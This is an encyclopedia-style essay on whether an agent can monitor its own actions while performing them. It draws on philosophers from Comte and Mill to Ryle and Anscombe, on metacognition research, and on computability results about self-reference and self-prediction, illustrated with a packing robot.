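# Can an agent monitor its own actions while performing them?

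## What it means to monitor an action while it happens

Self-monitoring is an agent's gathering of information about its own activity. A student who realises halfway down a page that she has absorbed nothing is monitoring her reading while she reads. She could also finish the chapter, test herself, and work out from the result where her attention drifted. People and some machines do both, but since the nineteenth century philosophers and psychologists have argued about whether the first is possible when the activity is thinking. Auguste Comte objected that a thinker cannot split into one who reasons and one who watches, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky held, in *Momentary Mental State*, that consciousness concerns the records of recent thoughts and not the present. Whether they were right depends partly on what counts as monitoring and partly on how short a period "while" covers.

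### Agents and actions

In very general terms, an agent is a being that can act, but many philosophers prefer a narrower definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard conception, on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Someone who intentionally turns on a light may thereby alert a burglar without intending to. She may follow every movement of her hand and still have no idea that she is alerting anyone, so even faultless monitoring covers an action only under the descriptions the agent has for it.

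Philosophers disagree about whether machines and simple organisms are agents. Daniel Dennett would ascribe beliefs and desires, and agency with them, wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour. Donald Davidson thought that such attitudes require language, which would exclude animals. Others accept more basic kinds of agency that need no mental representations. The problem of monitoring one's own actions comes up on any of these views, so "agent" here means any person, animal or machine that acts towards a goal.

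On a common view, a movement is an action, and not just something that happens to a body, when the right beliefs and desires cause it. Davidson himself raised a problem for this view with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. A belief and a desire caused the movement, yet he did not let go on purpose. Harry Frankfurt concluded that whether a movement is an action depends on what happens during it, and in particular on whether something is guiding it. He defined action as behaviour whose course can be adjusted to compensate for interfering forces, a definition the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adopts. Related proposals require sensitivity to feedback. The climber's movement fails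 that test too, because his hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier.

If Frankfurt is right, every action includes some flow of information while it happens, since nothing can correct for a disturbance without detecting it. But the information may concern only the position of a hand, and the process that uses it may be as crude as a thermostat. Frankfurt's view therefore leaves open whether an agent can keep track of its reasoning in the same way.

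### What there is to monitor

A robot that packs goods into boxes might choose a box from several sizes for each order, then lift the goods in with its arm. If the arm slips halfway through a lift, the robot needs information about an outward movement to recover, namely where the gripper is and where it should be by then.

Then the box turns out to be too small. The arm did nothing wrong this time, so the robot has to examine the reasoning that chose the box. Perhaps its program gave too much weight to saving cardboard. If the robot reaches that diagnosis and the warehouse manager wants to know how far to trust it, the robot has to account for the examination itself, including which steps of its reasoning it reviewed and which it skipped.

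These are different tasks. A bystander with a camera can detect the arm slipping about as well as the robot's own sensors can. The choice of box leaves no outward trace except the box itself, unless the robot stores or reports the steps that led to it. The examination is a further piece of reasoning, which the robot may or may not have tracked while it was handling the cardboard.

Monitoring is registering what is going on, so it also differs from reflection, which is judging what is going on and the reasons for it. Christine Korsgaard gives a well-known account of reflection in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures available from The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024). She argues that a lower animal perceives and wants things but keeps its attention on the world, while human beings can also attend to their own perceiving and wanting. A person with a strong impulse to act can step back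 and ask whether it is really a reason to act. Korsgaard does not think this ability makes people certain about their own minds, which in her view they know no more surely than anything else.

Korsgaard also says that the reflective mind needs a reason, and that it cannot commit itself or go forward while it is still reflecting. Taken literally, this would mean that an agent cannot reflect on an action while performing it, even if it can monitor the action. The robot can register its grip throughout a lift, but an agent still asking whether to lift has either not started or has stopped. However, Korsgaard is discussing what gives reasons their authority, not how long anything takes, and her remark does not rule out that someone who has decided to lift a box could start having doubts while lifting it. Still, it gives us reason not to assume that whatever is true of monitoring is also true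 of reflection.

Very young children may monitor without reflecting. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a study in which 20-month-olds turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was. Children that age do not yet talk about their mental states. Some psychologists take this as evidence that a feeling of uncertainty is enough to guide behaviour. Others hold that a creature monitors its uncertainty only if it represents itself as uncertain, and they attribute the children's behaviour to simple learning about what brings rewards. The same dispute applies to the robot, since a signal that its grip is failing can trigger a correction whether or not anything in the machine amounts to the judgement "I am losing my grip".

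### Two levels

Much of the psychology of self-monitoring uses a scheme that Nelson and Narens (1990) developed in *Metamemory* for the study of memory. They divide cognitive processes into an object level, which deals with the task, and a meta level, which monitors and controls the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow of commands back, which start, continue or end an activity. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone. A speaker doesn't learn what is happening at the other end by speaking, so a system that has control still needs monitoring as a separate component.

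Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, illustrates the levels with a student preparing for an examination. She reads, connects the material with what she remembers, fills gaps by inference and tries to memorise the result. At the same time, she monitors her progress and changes her approach when it goes badly.

The meta level contains a working model of the object level, which incoming information keeps up to date, but the object level has no model of the meta level. Nelson and Narens distinguish their scheme from similar arrangements. A spy who receives information about a system but cannot affect it monitors the system without controlling it. Two heads of department who tell each other about their departments exchange information, but neither stands at a meta level to the other.

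The robot's programs for moving the arm and choosing the box would be at the object level. A supervising program at the meta level might hold the arm's current height, the load's weight and the gripper's tendency to slip on damp cardboard. This kind of information makes up a self-model, an agent's representation of its own states, abilities and habits, which it can use to predict or explain itself. The robot would also need information about the supervising program to explain how it examined its choice of box. Nelson and Narens allow for further levels but did not need them in their study of memory.

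A self-model can be wrong. Nelson and Narens treat introspection, by which people form judgements about their own minds in a way that outsiders cannot, as an instrument whose distortions can be studied. In one experiment they report, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it on a test, but they then recalled only 49 per cent. Some may simply have had enough of studying, but the gap is large. Nelson and Narens also note that someone who judges how well they have learned an item just after studying it may be relying on short-term memory, which will not help them by the time of the test. Preliminary results suggested that people predict their later recall better if they wait a little before judging, so the moment closest to an activity is not always the best time to assess it.

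### During, afterwards and in between

Concurrent monitoring means gathering information about an action, or about the thinking behind it, while it is still going on. Retrospective review means using a record to examine a finished action or a finished part of one. A record can be any stored trace the agent can consult, such as a memory or a log file.

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think on the job, drew a similar distinction between reflection-in-action and reflection-on-action. Yanow and Tsoukas (2009), in *What is Reflection-In-Action?*, treat these as two ends of a continuum. They describe a man whose boss shouts at him about a schedule change he never made. Working out later how the mix-up happened is reflection-on-action. If he had noticed during the conversation that he and his boss were attacking and defending, and had steered it elsewhere, that would have been reflection-in-action.

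Schön's own example is less clear-cut. While building a gate, he ran into a problem he had not foreseen and stopped to think it through. Yanow and Tsoukas object that this was calm thinking at a distance in time from the action. They are right about the carpentry, which had stopped by then. But Schön was reviewing it partway through the longer action of building the gate, and he could still use whatever he worked out to finish it.

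Most cases between concurrent monitoring and retrospective review are pauses like this. Pauses take time, and not every task allows them. Yanow and Tsoukas cite an estimate that fire commanders make about 80 per cent of their decisions in under a minute. Because the activity has already stopped during a pause, the agent also has to rely on a record of it, even if that record is only a few seconds of memory.

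Whether a check happens "at the same time" as an action therefore depends on which action is meant and how long it lasts. A check every second is concurrent with an hour's work, but a single keystroke is over in a fraction of a second, so the same check comes too late and can only review it. Timescale matters even for the simplest feedback loops, such as the one that the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in 1960 as test, operate, test, exit. The robot compares its grip with the grip it needs, tightens, compares again, and carries on once the two match. Testing and tightening alternate within the loop, though they are concurrent when the lift is considered as a whole.

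Language models raise the same question of scale. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that computes, from a given text, how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and running through all its layers again (a forward pass) to get the next. When a model processes a sentence it has just written, it is reviewing that sentence after completing it but while still writing the answer.

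### Interference

Doing two things at once often makes one of them worse. In self-monitoring, interference means that acting and monitoring at the same time makes the action worse or slower, or the monitoring less accurate. Interference has two sources, which need different remedies.

Suppose the robot has a single processor, and the program examining the choice of box takes processor time from the program that steadies the arm, so the arm wobbles. This is competition between monitoring and action for the same limited resource. Competition can equally impair the monitoring, so that the arm stays steady but the examination skips steps.

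Suppose the robot has a second processor, so it has enough computing power to monitor its work, and it tests its hold on each box by squeezing harder for a moment. The squeeze dents the box. This is disruption, in which monitoring changes how the robot carries out the action. More capacity solves the problem of competition, but preventing the dents requires a gentler test. The worry about disruption is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*, Butcher Ding appears to reach complete harmony with his work by ceasing to think about it.

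Some interference is acceptable, but it becomes severe when the loss outweighs what the monitoring gains. Suppose the robot packs 600 boxes an hour, and a grip check during every lift reduces this to 570 but prevents ten drops. The robot then packs three fewer boxes for each drop the check prevents. That is worthwhile if the boxes contain glassware, but if they contain pillows, the warehouse would do better to switch the check off, because a drop does almost no harm.

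## Whether a thinker can be actor and observer at once

### Comte's argument

Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive* (1830), was attacking psychologists who claimed to study the mind scientifically by observing it from within. He thought there were only two proper ways to learn how the intellect works. One is to study the organs it depends on, and the other is to examine the methods that scientists have actually used to make their discoveries. He ruled out observing one's own reasoning because he thought it was impossible. His argument has two premises:

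1. An observer must be distinct from what it observes.
2. When people try to observe their own reasoning, the organ that would do the observing is the same organ that is doing the reasoning.

It follows that nobody can observe their own reasoning while it is going on.

Comte supported the first premise with an analogy to vision. People had once explained sight by saying that light forms pictures of objects on the retina. Physiologists objected that we would then need another eye to look at the pictures. Comte thought the objection applied even more strongly to a mind that is supposed to look at its own thoughts.

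The second premise is a claim about anatomy. Comte accepted that people can observe their own passions, because he believed that the organs of passion are separate from the organs of observation. But he expected little from such observation, because the strong passions most worth examining leave a person unable to observe anything.

He also objected to the psychologists' method. They advised people to shut out sensation and, above all, to avoid intellectual work, since even the simplest calculation would end inner observation. But anyone who followed this advice would have stopped thinking and would have nothing left to observe.

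This complaint is about interference, and it would hold even if the argument about organs failed. Immanuel Kant had raised a related worry in the preface to *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), where he wrote that observing one's own mind alters and distorts the state being observed. He later added, in his *Anthropology*, that people do not observe themselves while their impulses are active, and that the impulses are at rest when they do. Kant was describing disruption, whereas Comte's example of the calculation is closer to competition, because the sum and the observation both need the thinker's attention. Practice, or a differently built mind, might reduce either problem. The argument about organs makes a stronger claim, because if an observer must be distinct from what it observes, no amount of practice will help.

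However, the first premise is too strong. A thermometer registers its own temperature, and an eye can see itself in a mirror. A computer with a single processor can run a program that lists every program running on it, including the one making the list. The eye and the computer do need something to carry information about themselves back to them, such as the mirror or a table in the computer's memory. The computer also has to switch between making the list and doing its other work. So Comte may be right that an organ fully occupied with reasoning cannot observe itself at the same instant, but a thinker could still reason for a moment, check, and carry on.

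### Attention and memory

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill admired much of Comte's system but was surprised that this argument had ever convinced anyone. *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865) gives two replies. The first is that a mind can attend to several things at once. Mill cites the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton, who held that if you throw a handful of marbles on the floor, you can take in about six of them together. Mill concedes that dividing attention weakens it, but argues that "a difficulty is not an impossibility".

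This works better against the complaint about calculation than against the argument about organs. The marbles are all outside the mind, so seeing six of them at once doesn't show that a person could attend to her own reasoning along with other things. Still, if a mind can follow several things at once, Comte needs a reason why its own activity could never be one of them, and his only reason is that the observing organ and the observed organ are the same.

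Mill's second reply is that we can study a mental act through memory, a moment after it happens, and he thinks we get our best knowledge of our intellectual acts this way. Someone who has just multiplied 17 by 6 can usually say whether she added 60 and 42 or doubled 51, even if she was not watching herself at the time. Here Mill does not contest Comte's conclusion but denies that it matters much, because remembering an act moments later can supply the knowledge that Comte thought was out of reach. Memory may even be quick enough to be useful during the activity. Someone doing a long calculation can use her memory of one step to correct it before she starts the next.

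Mill also argued that Comte's alternatives depend on the method Comte had ruled out. To learn about the mind by watching other people, we have to interpret the signs of what they are thinking, and Mill doubted that we could do this without knowing from our own case what the signs mean. Comte hoped to study the brain through an improved version of phrenology, the now-discredited theory that each mental faculty has its own region of the brain. Mill pointed out that nobody can show that two things correspond by observing only one of them.

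Scharff (1995), in *Mill versus Comte on Interior Observation*, argues that Mill misunderstood what Comte was attacking. In Scharff's view, Comte meant to reject a spurious metaphysical procedure that resembled Descartes' meditations, whereas Mill was defending ordinary empirical introspection. This reading fits Comte's mockery of people who empty their minds to look into them. But Comte's argument about organs does not depend on Descartes or meditation, and if it were sound, it would rule out ordinary introspection as well.

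The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quotes both men and thinks Mill is mostly right in practice. But he agrees with Comte that a feeling must already be past before anyone can name or judge it. Merely having feelings is not enough to understand them, he argues, or babies would be infallible psychologists. According to James, someone who says "I am angry" is already in a different state, the state of saying so, and her anger has lost some of its force, even though she seems to feel and observe it in a single act.

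James's example doesn't quite establish his conclusion. Being angry and saying so may be different states, but two different states can occur together unless a mind can be in only one at a time. He also limits the practical importance of the point in a footnote, where he says that if a state such as tiredness is present before we name it and returns afterward, we run little risk of error in talking as if the state knew itself.

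The risk is greater with brief or complicated states. James doubts that anyone can be sure of the exact order of feelings in rapid succession, or of the motive behind many of their actions. He concludes that introspection is fallible, like all other observation, and that the only safeguard is to check each report against what we learn later. Because introspection works from memory, it is also open to errors of memory.

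James quotes the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who also preferred memory to immediate observation. But Wundt thought both methods would miss involuntary and barely conscious processes almost entirely, because trying to observe them interferes with them and they seldom stay in memory. If so, Mill's reply works for deliberate reasoning, such as the multiplication, but fails for many of the processes that accompany it.

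### Awareness without observation

Mill ends his reply by saying that we can directly observe whatever we are directly aware of. The philosopher Franz Brentano denied this in *Psychologie vom empirischen Standpunkte* (1874). He distinguished inner perception, which he thought we have all the time, from inner observation, which he thought impossible.

Inner observation would require two mental acts, one directed at the other, while inner perception requires only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* gives the example of someone who sees a tree. The tree is the main object of her experience, but she is also aware that she is seeing it, not hearing or touching it. Brentano held that this awareness is part of the seeing itself. Since there is no second act, no third act is needed to make her aware of it.

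Brentano used anger to show how observing a feeling differs from being aware of it. If a person tries to observe her anger while she is feeling it, it disappears. Once it is over, her attention can no longer interfere with it, and she can examine it in memory much as she would examine a physical object. Brentano therefore agreed with Comte that inner observation of a present state is impossible, and with Mill that we study our minds through memory. He added that she can remember her anger because she was aware of it while she was angry. *Brentano's Project of Descriptive Psychology* explains that he thought our knowledge of other people depends on this too, because to attribute anger to someone else is to attribute a feeling like one we have had and now remember.

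If Brentano is right, every thinker monitors her own thinking in a minimal sense, and this cannot compete with the thinking because it is not a separate activity. But she doesn't learn much from it. She can be aware that she is adding without noticing that she forgot to carry a one. She also can't choose to watch more closely. Brentano held that a faint mental act comes with an equally faint awareness of it, so she could become more aware of a faint thought only if the thought became stronger.

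Brentano's view also implies that there are no unconscious mental acts. But some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to moving objects they say they cannot see, a condition known as blindsight. He could reply that they see the objects with such low intensity that they are barely aware of seeing them, but this reply seems able to explain away any counterexample.

The example of anger also fails to show that all inner observation is impossible, because observing a state seems to destroy it in some cases and not in others. People can attend closely to a toothache without making it go away. Anger may be unusual because it depends on thoughts about whatever provoked it, so turning one's attention elsewhere weakens it.

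### One part observing another

Anatomy could refute Comte's second premise, that the organ of reasoning and the organ of observation are the same, and his own views already made it doubtful. According to Mill, Comte accepted that the intellectual region of the brain contains separate organs of meditation and observation. He had said that people can observe their passions because the organs of passion and observation are separate, so he should have accepted that they can observe their reasoning too. He might have answered that the organs of observation can only be directed at the outside world, but that would be a fact about how human beings happen to be built, not the "invincible necessity" he claimed.

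The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene gives a modern version of this reply. He restates Comte's problem as whether a brain can think and observe itself thinking at the same time, and answers that it can because different parts do different jobs. Many parts process information unconsciously. Some of the results become available to a wider system, in which the prefrontal cortex has a central role, and the person can then report them. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz explained blindsight similarly. He proposed that the brain has a monitoring system outside the chain of visual processing, and that the two have become disconnected in patients with blindsight, so they can still react to what is in front of them but can't comment on it.

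Minsky described a similar arrangement as a design in *B-Brains*, a chapter of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). He divides a brain into an A-brain, connected to the outside world, and a B-brain, connected only to the A-brain. For example, B can detect that A keeps repeating itself and make it stop, or detect that A is lost in detail and make it take a broader view. B does not need to understand A's goals. Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess how a client works without mastering the client's profession. In the terms that Nelson and Narens used for memory, A is the object level and B the meta level.

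Giving A and B their own machinery removes much of the competition between them, but B can still disrupt A. In Minsky's example, A is adding up a long column of numbers. B has no concept of a sum and detects only that A is doing the same thing over and over, so it treats A as stuck in a loop and interferes. Comte feared the opposite disruption, in which a calculation would end the observation. Minsky suggests that a person whose mind worked this way might find it hard to concentrate and complain of being bored. He also warns that if A and B watch each other too closely, the system might become unstable.

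Some philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle and Wittgenstein, such as Peter Hacker, reject the idea that one part of a brain can observe another. They argue that only a whole human being or animal can see, think or observe. We can watch a stomach digest food, but in this view nothing that happens among neurons counts as holding an opinion or drawing a conclusion. They say neurons that fire in response to something indicate it, as smoke indicates fire, but do not represent it as a picture or a description would.

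These neo-Aristotelians think that Comte's problem rests on a mistake, because introspection is not a kind of observation. A child who learns to say "I see a rose" does so by looking at the rose. She later learns to mention her eyesight when someone asks how she knows the rose is there. She never looks at her own seeing, and she has no inner eye to do it with. She can tell people what she sees, feels or thinks, and reflect on it, because she has learned a language with words for these things.

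The objection is a good one against any theory that treats the prefrontal cortex as a little person watching the rest of the brain, because such a theory would bring back the problem of the second eye. It is weaker against the idea that one part of a system can monitor another. A smoke alarm doesn't observe or represent anything in the neo-Aristotelian sense, but it can still warn people of a fire. Similarly, a B-brain needs only signals that vary reliably with what the A-brain is doing.

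The smoke alarm example doesn't show whether the agent knows what its parts register. In blindsight, some part of the patient's brain registers a movement while the patient sincerely denies having seen anything. So dividing an agent into parts shows that something in it can monitor its reasoning, but not that the agent itself can. For that, the signals would at least have to reach whatever the agent uses to make decisions and answer questions.

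### Knowing what one is doing without looking

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe also thought that self-knowledge need not involve observation, but she was writing about action. In *Intention* (1957), she argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. If a woman is opening a window and someone in the next room asks what she is doing, she can say "opening the window" straight away, without watching her arms to work it out.

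Anscombe illustrates the difference between knowing what one is doing and observing it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and correcting the list would not fix it. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's list. The detective's knowledge comes from observation and has to match what happens, whereas the shopper's knowledge of what he is doing is more like his own list, because it guides what happens.

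If Anscombe is right, an agent often doesn't need the split into actor and observer that Comte asked for. Someone adding a column of numbers knows from her own intention that she is adding. This knowledge doesn't interfere with her adding, since the intention is what keeps her doing it.

Donald Davidson offered a counterexample, which suggests that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. A man writing on a stack of paper and carbon sheets presses hard because he intends to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, and he may even doubt it. But if the tenth copy is coming out legible, he is intentionally making ten copies.

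Anscombe's defenders have two possible replies. One is that the man may still be making ten copies even if this stroke has not reached the bottom sheet, since he could check and go over the writing again. This doesn't help if he has only one chance. The other is that he does know what he is doing under a more modest description, namely that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies. This seems right, but it covers only what he is trying to do, which he knows without looking. Whether it is working matters most for monitoring, and he has to look to find that out. To look, he must stop writing and lift the sheets, and what he reads on the tenth is a record of what he has just done.

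Reasoning has the same gap. The woman adding the column knows that she is adding it, but not that she is adding it correctly. If she makes a slip without noticing, her intention doesn't change, so she can't detect the slip from her intention alone. She does need the intention as a standard for checking her work, because without it she couldn't tell whether a result was a mistake. But she also needs information about what she has actually done, and it is still unclear whether she can get it while she is adding.

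### Minsky's case for records

In *How do we recognize Consciousness?*, part of his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky argues that a brain cannot think about what it is thinking right now. At best, it can consult records of some of its recent activities. He allows that one part of a brain can think about what other parts have been doing, but only after at least a small delay. If someone asks whether you are aware that you are touching your ear, you may well say yes. But the parts of your brain that produce the answer are reacting to signals from other parts, which were themselves reacting to something earlier.

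Minsky had already given his reasons in *Self-Examination*, another chapter of *The Society of Mind*. Signals take time to pass between the parts of a mind, so it makes little sense to speak of its "present state". Every attempt to reflect on the mind's state also changes it. The systems that control our memory also seem to have too little temporary memory to represent their own activities in much detail, so any part of a mind is unlikely ever to have a complete description of the others.

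No signal travels instantly, so any monitor in a brain or a machine works with information that is at least slightly out of date. Faster components can shorten this delay but can't remove it.

But the same is true of observing anything else. Suppose a driver needs a tenth of a second to register what is in front of her. If the car ahead is travelling at 30 metres a second, she sees it 3 metres behind its current position. We still say that she watches the road while she drives. If a signal that is a tenth of a second old counts as a record, then all perception relies on records, and Minsky has not found a weakness specific to self-knowledge.

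In practice, an agent can monitor an activity while performing it only if the activity outlasts the delay before signals about it arrive. The woman adding a column can find out about a slip in the second row while she still has twenty rows to go. A single brief thought, like a keystroke, may be over before any signal about it arrives, and Minsky is right that the agent can then only look back.

His second reason, that reflecting changes the state, is partly a matter of principle, since reflecting is itself part of a mind's overall state. But this change is harmless unless reflecting also alters the activity being examined, which depends on how the agent is built. Brentano's angry person has to turn her attention away from whatever made her angry. A B-brain that received copies of A's signals and sent nothing back could leave A's sum undisturbed, like Nelson and Narens's spy, but it could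 not correct A's mistakes.

Minsky compares reflecting on one's mental state to photographing something that moves too fast, so the picture always comes out blurred. The comparison fits his point about delay better than his point about change, since taking a photograph does not usually change its subject. It also suggests a remedy, because a faster shutter takes a sharper picture of the same movement.

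The shortage of memory depends mostly on how the thinker is built. Minsky was writing about human beings, and an engineer could give a machine far more storage for this purpose than a person seems to have. If an A-brain consists of 1,000 switches and a B-brain saves the position of every switch at every step, then after 1,000 steps B has stored a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph on a phone. B would then have a complete record of what A did, although it might still not understand it. But the record would include none of B's own activity. Minsky suggests adding a C-brain to watch B, but then there would be no record of C.

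## Why no act of monitoring covers itself completely

### Ryle on comments and their targets

Adding a D-brain to watch Minsky's C-brain would only leave D unwatched. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought this kind of gap has nothing to do with how brains work. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he calls an action "higher order" if we can't describe it without mentioning another action, real or supposed. Reviewing is of a higher order than writing, because a review has to be a review of something, while we can describe how someone wrote a book without mentioning its reviews. Ryle doesn't mean that higher-order actions are better, and he points out that blackmailing a deserter is of a higher order than deserting.

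People also direct higher-order actions at themselves, and Ryle thought they learn to do so from dealing with others. A child who has listened to stories and told them finds that she can tell one to herself. After adults have caught her being insincere and she has caught others, she eventually catches herself. On this view, self-monitoring is an ordinary social skill applied to oneself. It requires no special inner perception, and it is as fallible as monitoring other people.

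A comment is a different action from the one it is about, so self-commentary is, in Ryle's phrase, "logically condemned to eternal penultimacy". If a woman adding a column of numbers thinks "I'm going too fast", she is commenting on her adding, not on that thought. She may then think "no, that was unfair", but this new thought is about the previous one, not itself. Every comment she makes on her own conduct therefore leaves out at least the act of making that comment.

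Ryle illustrates this with a singing-master who criticises a pupil by parodying each word the pupil sings. If the pupil sings slowly enough, the master can parody every word before the next one comes. The master then decides to treat his own singing the same way, and to parody every word he utters, including the parodies. After he sings the first word and parodies it, he has to parody the parody, and then parody that, so he never reaches the second word of the song. Singing faster doesn't help, because there is always one sound he has made but not yet mimicked.

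An agent that tries to monitor everything it does has the same problem as a diarist who tries to record everything she does. Writing the diary is one of the things she does, so she adds a line saying that she wrote up the day at ten o'clock. But the diary doesn't mention that she wrote this line, and if she adds another line to say so, the diary doesn't mention that she wrote the new one.

These examples show that at any moment there is some act on which the agent has not yet commented, but not that there is some act on which the agent can never comment. Someone who gets letters every day may always have one she hasn't opened, even though she opens every letter within a day of getting it. Ryle says explicitly that whatever one comment leaves out can be the target of the very next one, and that the singing-master eventually parodies every sound he makes.

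However, doing this means the singing-master never sings his song. An agent with other things to do has to stop commenting at some point, and the last thing it did before stopping stays unexamined unless the agent returns to it later. People also die, so each of us will do something we never comment on, though someone else still can.

Ryle's argument is much weaker than Comte's. It implies only that a check does not also check itself. It doesn't rule out the woman noticing how fast she is adding while she adds, because her adding and her noticing are different acts. Nor does it rule out a packing robot checking its grip throughout a lift, but if the grip sensor sticks, the robot needs something else to detect the fault.

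### Whether a state can be partly about itself

Ryle's claim that a higher-order action cannot be its own target is too strong as it stands, because some things do seem to be about themselves. "This sentence has five words" is true of itself. Ryle himself discusses similar expressions, such as "this page", which refers to the page it is printed on. A diarist who writes "I am writing this line in bed" has recorded the writing of that line.

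Brentano applied the same idea to the mind when he held that seeing a tree includes being aware of seeing it. Some philosophers of consciousness still defend such views, which they call self-representational, partly because these views don't need an endless series of states, each making us aware of the one before.

Examples of self-reference aren't enough to show that an act of monitoring can cover itself completely. A diary line that records where the diarist was when she wrote it doesn't cover whether her handwriting was legible or whether she was telling the truth. She could add "and this is true", but a liar would add the same words. A monitor is useful only if it gives a different signal when something goes wrong, and a state that monitors itself may misreport a fault because of that fault. So anyone who claims that monitoring can cover itself completely has to show that the part of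 the state that is about itself varies reliably with how well the rest is working.

The defender also has to show that the self-description can be complete. "This sentence has five words" leaves out how many letters it has. Adding the letter count would lengthen the sentence, so both numbers would have to change. People have composed sentences that correctly state how often each letter of the alphabet occurs in them, but they did it by counting, changing the draft and counting again until the numbers were right. The checking happened outside the sentence, and a reader who doubts the result has to count the letters herself.

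A mental state could therefore cover part of itself, as Brentano thought, and still leave most of itself out. How much of itself a system can cover is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on whether the system has to describe its program, its current state or what it will do next.

### A program that has its own text

It may seem that nothing could contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. For computer programs this is wrong. The American mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own complete text and do anything with it that a program can do with a text. His result is known as the recursion theorem. Take any computable procedure f that works on two inputs, the text of a program and some other data x. Then there is a program e such that, for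 every x,

e(x) = f(e, x).

Running e on x gives the same result as running f on x together with e's own text. If f just prints the program text it receives, then e is a quine, a program that prints its own text.

An instruction in English shows how this avoids the regress:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

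Anyone who obeys this instruction will write out that exact instruction. Its words appear once as an order and once as the material the order works on. The second copy doesn't need to contain a third, because the reader uses the same material twice.

So the robot could hold the full text of its own packing program and compare it with the version the warehouse manager approved. Some programming languages go further and let a running program inspect and change parts of its own execution. But the text alone is of little use for monitoring, because it is the same whether the arm is lifting a box or idle, and whether the box was the right size or too small. A cook who knows a recipe by heart can still forget whether she has added the salt. To monitor what it is doing, the robot needs to know its current state, which changes at every step.

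### More states than records

Suppose a machine's entire memory consists of ten bits, so it can be in 2^10 = 1,024 different states. Its designer reserves four of the bits for a record that is supposed to show the whole machine's state at every moment. But four bits have only 2^4 = 16 possible settings, too few to distinguish 1,024 states. Each setting of the record is compatible with 64 states, because the other six bits can take any of 2^6 = 64 settings while the record stays the same.

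The record can be complete if most of the 1,024 states never occur. For example, if each of the other six bits is always a copy of some bit in the record, the machine can only be in one of 16 states, and the record identifies which. But the six bits then add no information, so a four-bit machine would work just as well.

A larger record doesn't solve the problem either. If a machine has n bits and its record has k of them, each record is compatible with 2^(n−k) states. In a ten-bit machine, a five-bit record is compatible with 32 states and a nine-bit record with two. The record always identifies the state only if it takes up all ten bits, but then the record is the whole machine and no bits are left for other work.

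The machine could instead copy its state to a separate ten-bit disk. But the machine and disk together have 20 bits, and there is still no complete record of all 20, just as the B-brain could record all of A but not itself.

A theorem in the philosophy of physics extends this limit beyond machines made of bits. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or partly by chance. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem in a way that connects it more clearly with counting. The observer can't tell apart two states of the whole system that differ only outside the observer, and every nontrivial case has at least one such pair. In classical physics,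 this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system. In the ten-bit machine, the record is the observer, and it has four bits that can vary, while the whole machine has ten.

Breuer's theorem rules out distinguishing all the states, but few agents would need to. The robot has to know whether its grip is firm, which takes one bit, and with four bits it could distinguish 16 degrees of firmness. The theorem also concerns only present states, so it doesn't rule out the observer finding out later, say from an engineer's measurements, what state it was in. In practice, an agent is more likely to run short of memory, as Minsky thought people do.

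### Simulating oneself

A machine that has its own program text could try to work out its states by simulating itself from the beginning, instead of storing them. Suppose it needs five steps of computing to simulate one of its own steps. After 100 steps, it has covered the first 20 and is 80 behind. After 1,000 steps, it is 800 behind. If it has done nothing but simulate since it started, the 20 steps it covered in its first 100 were also spent simulating, and they covered only the first four.

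A computer that simulates itself wouldn't get ahead of its own actions by switching to a faster processor, because it would then have to simulate a faster machine. But a separate machine that runs ten times as fast could get ahead of it. While the original takes 100 steps, the other takes 1,000 and simulates 200 of the original's steps, so it has already computed what the original will do over its next 100 steps.

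The machine could also predict its own result before reaching it if it found a shortcut. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time could predict its total by calculating 100 × 101 ÷ 2 = 5,050, which is much quicker. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd asks whether a shortcut could work for every decision. He treats decision makers as programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit, and counts a failure to answer in time as a no.

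We can picture a table with a numbered row for each program that answers yes-or-no questions within a time limit, and a numbered column for each question. Each entry is that program's answer to that question. If some method could work out any entry within the time limit, we could use it to build a program that answers question 1 with the opposite of program 1's answer, question 2 with the opposite of program 2's answer, and so on. This new program would also keep within the time limit, so it would have its own row in the table. If it were program 7, its answer to question 7 would have to be the opposite of program 7's answer, which is its own answer. That is impossible, so there is no such method.

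Lloyd concludes that any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide. Usually this only delays the prediction. He notes that the contrarian's answers can be computed in a time proportional to the square of the time limit, so if the limit is 1,000 steps, about a million might be enough. But without a time limit, no general method can tell, for every decider, whether it will ever reach a decision. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running.

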